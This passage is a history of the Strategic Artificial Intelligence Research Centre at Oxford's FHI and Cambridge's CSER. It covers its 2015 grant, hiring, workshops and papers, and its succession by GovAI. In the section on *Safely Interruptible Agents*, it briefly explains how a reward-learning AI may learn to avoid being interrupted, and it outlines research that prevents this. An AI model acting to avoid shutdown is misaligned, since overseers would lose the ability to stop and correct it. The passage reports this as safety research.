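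However, FHI was not consistent about this. The *FHI Annual Review 2016* treats technical AI safety and AI strategy as separate research areas, and mentions the centre's new policy researcher under strategy. In a 2017 update, FHI wrote of connecting new AI research to the centre's work "on AI policy", as if the technical team were outside the centre. The technical line may have been partly a label for research that FHI was doing anyway.

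The main programme to grow out of the centre, the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), returned to the original subject. FLI added text to Kumar's page in about 2018 that describes GovAI as concerned with the social and political systems that influence AI, rather than the technical problems of making AI safe.

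## Setting up the centre in Oxford and Cambridge

In July 2015 SAIRC had a grant but no staff. FHI hired two researchers for it by the summer of 2016, and one of them soon left for DeepMind. CSER planned to hire an AI policy researcher in Cambridge in spring 2016, but by that summer the hire was no longer certain.

### The announcements

Oxford announced the grant on 1 July 2015. The Oxford Martin School, which FHI belonged to, repeated the news the next day. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted three short paragraphs about it on 14 July.

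The University of Oxford predicted that the grant would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on "technical and policy responses" to AI smarter than people, but it gave no staff numbers for FHI or any other institute. The claim was modest because the field had few other institutes. AI Impacts estimated that FHI and MIRI did nearly all such work in 2014. The claim also depends on which staff are counted, since some of FHI's staff worked on insurance or population ethics.

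By 4 December, the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) was describing FHI as already the largest institute of its kind, although FHI was only then advertising SAIRC's first posts. Either FHI had reached that size without the centre, or the School had restated the July forecast as fact.

In July Bostrom said that the grant would let "Oxford" form the largest group in the world, and did not mention Cambridge, but his colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie described a joint centre. Emphasising Oxford would be normal for the university's own press office, but SAIRC's staffing turned out to favour Oxford just as heavily.

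### Leadership, premises and money

Kumar lists Bostrom as SAIRC's director, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named no other investigator in its list of awards. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who by then ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes himself as co-investigator. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) describes the two as leading SAIRC together. FLI had asked for a lead investigator at each institution, so Bostrom was presumably responsible for the whole grant and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Cambridge part.

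SAIRC does not seem to have had its own premises. MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) called it "an extension of two existing institutions". The surviving business directory description, *Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre AI Hubs*, states that FHI "houses" the centre and gives FHI's administrative email address as the contact. SAIRC had a name, a logo and a budget, but in Oxford it was essentially a programme within FHI. FHI's offices were in Littlegate House in central Oxford, which Sandberg remembers as a labyrinthine building full of small university research groups.

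It is unclear how the two universities divided the money. Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists the full £1 million and describes the grant as a joint project with Oxford. Sandberg seems to count the full sum as FHI's. The best evidence is that FHI advertised three fellowships and CSER planned one, which suggests that Oxford expected to spend most of the grant. Over three years, £1 million would have provided about £83,000 a year for each of these four posts. The grant also had to cover workshops, travel and overheads, which left little room for more staff.

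### The Oxford fellowships

FHI advertised SAIRC's first posts five months after the award. Conn (2015), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*, posted the advertisement on FLI's website on 8 December. The full text, in Practical Ethics' *Announcement*, sets a deadline of noon on 6 January 2016. Three of the four posts were for SAIRC:

- The technical fellow would work on the "control problem", the problem of keeping control of an AI that is more capable than people. FHI wanted someone who knew current machine learning and the companies and universities behind it. It also encouraged strong mathematicians and machine learning researchers with no experience of AI safety to apply, provided they were willing to switch.
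- The policy fellow would assess the economic and strategic effects of future technologies, identify the main risks and analyse what governments and others could do about them. FHI suggested a background in economics, political science, social science or risk analysis.
- The strategy fellow would study technologies that are possible in theory but do not yet exist, and that could affect how AI develops. FHI did not specify an academic background for this post.

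The strategy and policy fellows' work overlaps, but they start from different questions. For example, the strategy fellow might ask whether a new kind of computer could suddenly speed up AI, while the policy fellow might ask what a government should do if that happened.

The fourth post belonged to a separate project on how to make decisions about catastrophic risks under great uncertainty. The European Research Council funded the project with a €2 million grant, which was larger than the SAIRC grant that FHI also won in 2015.

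FHI is known to have filled two of SAIRC's three posts. It announced in *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits* that it had hired Jan Leike and Miles Brundage for the centre. A Future of Humanity Institute (2016) update lists their posts as machine learning research fellow and policy research fellow.

Leike worked on the theory of agents that learn by trial and error. One of his papers that year, on Thompson sampling, won the best student paper prize at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks one of its theories about the world at random, favouring the more likely ones, and acts for a while as if that theory were true. By the time FHI reviewed the year, Leike had moved to DeepMind, leaving SAIRC without its technical fellow. He remained an FHI research associate, and could easily keep working with his former colleagues because researchers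 from FHI and DeepMind met every week.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* names no replacement for Leike and no strategy fellow. FHI's other new researchers included Piers Millett, a specialist in biological weapons policy. FHI also hired Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate, as a research project manager. Flynn worked on AI strategy, so he may have partly met the need for a strategy fellow. Of the three fellowships FHI had advertised for SAIRC, only Brundage's was clearly filled at the end of 2016. FHI as a whole grew by a third that year, to about 24 people, including associates and support staff.

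### CSER's missing postdoc

On 3 December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge a much larger grant, £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, wrote that CFI would run for ten years, led by Cambridge with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Bostrom was to lead the Oxford part. CFI would study AI more broadly than CSER did, including nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh also announced that day that CSER would hire a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy "in the spring".

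By the following summer the plan was much less definite. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2016) wrote that it "may" recruit a postdoc if it could find a suitable candidate. The subject had also widened, and could now be either AI strategy and policy or "milestones and roadmapping", working out which steps AI is likely to pass through and in what order.

CSER grew from one researcher in September 2015 to eight in August 2016. The new researchers worked on biological risks, law, population ethics, forecasting methods and the culture of science, among other subjects. Only one, Yang Liu, worked mainly on AI. He studied decision theory, which concerns how a rational agent should choose.

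These appointments reflect CSER's other grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists three, of £1.8 million, £0.8 million and £0.3 million, all for research on extreme technological risks in general. Together they were worth nearly three times the whole SAIRC grant, of which CSER received only a share. CFI was larger still. Its average yearly budget was as large as SAIRC's total funding, although four universities shared the money.

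CSER did not explain why the postdoc was still only a possibility, but there are several plausible reasons:

- **It had found nobody suitable.** CSER made any appointment depend on this, but it did not mention having advertised the post or interviewed anyone.
- **CFI would cover the same ground.** CFI planned to recruit five postdocs in Cambridge from late autumn, for work that included AI policy and roadmapping. It would make sense for CSER to wait and see whom CFI hired. But Ó hÉigeartaigh had announced CFI and the CSER post together, so at that time he evidently saw room for both.
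- **CSER had too few administrators.** It described itself as "heavily ops-constrained", and most of its grants did not allow it to hire people for such roles. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* (2015), he mentioned being busy with funders' deadlines and CSER's own recruitment. This might explain a delay, but CSER still managed to appoint seven other researchers.
- **It had no money to spare.** CSER had committed all its current grant funding by the summer. That could mean that it had spent its SAIRC share on something else, but also that it was keeping the share for this post.

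CFI seems to me the likeliest reason for the delay, because the two sets of posts overlapped so closely.

CSER was doing some work on AI in the meantime. Liu and Price had written several papers on decision theory, and a working group on AI milestones had a paper in progress. But CSER listed AI strategy and policy, SAIRC's main subject, among its additional priorities for the coming year. It planned to work on this "in collaboration with" SAIRC and CFI, which suggests that SAIRC was a separate partner, although CSER was helping to run it.

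### The first year's work

FHI held two workshops in May 2016. For the first, ten people from MIRI flew to Oxford for a week on "The Control Problem in AI". Besides technical questions, they discussed how important AI was compared with other existential risks, and whether countries could build very capable AI together, as they had built the International Space Station.

The second workshop, held with CSER, lasted four days. FHI's review and FLI's list of SAIRC's activities both give its title as "Policies for Responsible AI Development", but FHI's update from that summer describes the event without mentioning AI. According to the update, the participants considered how to classify risks, the role of international governance, surveillance, and what funders could do to reduce existential risk. AI was probably one of several subjects, although the title suggests it was the only one.

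Bostrom, SAIRC's director, finished *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in April 2016. Openness here means how freely developers share their work. Sharing can help outsiders find faults, but it can also help competitors catch up, and a closer race may leave everyone less time for safety. The question had become topical four months earlier, when Musk, one of SAIRC's two funders, became co-chair of OpenAI. The new non-profit supported a form of openness and wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

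Brundage studied the same subject using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. By the end of the year he had a model of openness in AI and was turning it into a computer simulation. He also met policymakers at the European Commission in Brussels.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, drafted a paper on what AI researchers could learn from the atomic bomb. He considered how governments mobilised the people and materials they needed, how countries competed, and scientists' role in controlling the weapon afterwards. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had accepted the paper, but it was still a working draft when FHI reviewed the year. Ord also presented an early version of a paper on arms races, in which he suggested that fully rational competitors might have strong incentives to avoid a race in which everyone neglects safety.

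In December, Bostrom, Flynn and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, released a working paper called *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. Desiderata are what one wants a policy to achieve, so the three were working on how to judge policies before comparing particular ones.

The last and clearest joint project was a workshop that Brundage helped to organise on "bad actors", one of the dangers that Bostrom's team had named in their proposal. FHI expected participants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, a Yale Law School group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the workshop to 19 and 20 February 2017 and names CFI as a host alongside FHI and CSER. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI March 2017 Newsletter* (2017) confirms that FHI and CSER ran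 it.

### Which of this work was SAIRC's

FLI and FHI described SAIRC's work differently. Kumar's page for FLI, first published in September 2016, lists three papers, two workshops and eight ongoing projects under Bostrom's grant. FHI's review of the same year puts much of this work under other headings.

| Work that FLI lists under the grant | How FHI's 2016 review presents it |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's paper on openness | AI strategy |
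| Ord's draft on the atomic bomb | AI strategy |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | Technical AI safety, with one author from another programme |
| Workshop with MIRI | Technical AI safety |
| Workshop with CSER | AI strategy |
| Study of technology forecasting | Macrostrategy, FHI's research on humanity's long-term future |
| Setting up CFI | A separate grant from the Leverhulme Trust |

*Safely Interruptible Agents* is the most doubtful item on the list. If people often interrupt a machine that learns from rewards, it may learn to avoid being stopped, because interruptions reduce its rewards. The paper describes a way to interrupt certain kinds of machine repeatedly without teaching them to avoid it. It was also the most widely reported item, although *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter*, published by the Future of Life Institute (2016), calls the coverage "often hyperbolic".

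FLI lists the paper under Stuart Armstrong's name. The Future of Humanity Institute lists Laurent Orseau of DeepMind first and describes Armstrong as a fellow of the Alexander Tamas Initiative, an AI programme at FHI that was older than SAIRC. Armstrong's fellowship makes it unlikely that the paper depended on SAIRC's money, though SAIRC could still have paid for some of the work, since a researcher can draw on several grants.

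In its review, FHI uses SAIRC's name only for Brundage's post and the workshop on bad actors. FLI's list includes neither and does not mention Leike, so no piece of work is explicitly credited to SAIRC in both accounts. This may be partly because Leike and Brundage had only recently arrived when FLI's list appeared. FLI decided each year whether to continue a grant, which gave FHI a reason to report its results generously. The list is best read as a record of what FHI's researchers did on SAIRC's subjects, whoever paid for the work.

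The same overlap helps explain why sources give two founding dates for SAIRC. Kumar writes that it was founded in 2015, which is also the date in Timelines Wiki. Sandberg writes that SAIRC and CFI both started in 2016. CFI won its grant in December 2015 and opened in October 2016, so he was evidently counting from when a centre began work. SAIRC's first fellows arrived in 2016, so that date is right for SAIRC too on this basis. The 2015 date fits the award of its grant. FHI was already studying AI strategy before either date.

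### From SAIRC to GovAI

In 2016 Flynn and Dafoe also set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which had eleven researchers and more than thirty volunteers by the end of the year. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 and launched GovAI, the main programme to grow out of SAIRC, with Bostrom as co-director. GovAI became FHI's largest team. From 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI belonged to, stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. GovAI left the university in 2021 to escape these restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI stayed at Oxford but lost many of its researchers. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.
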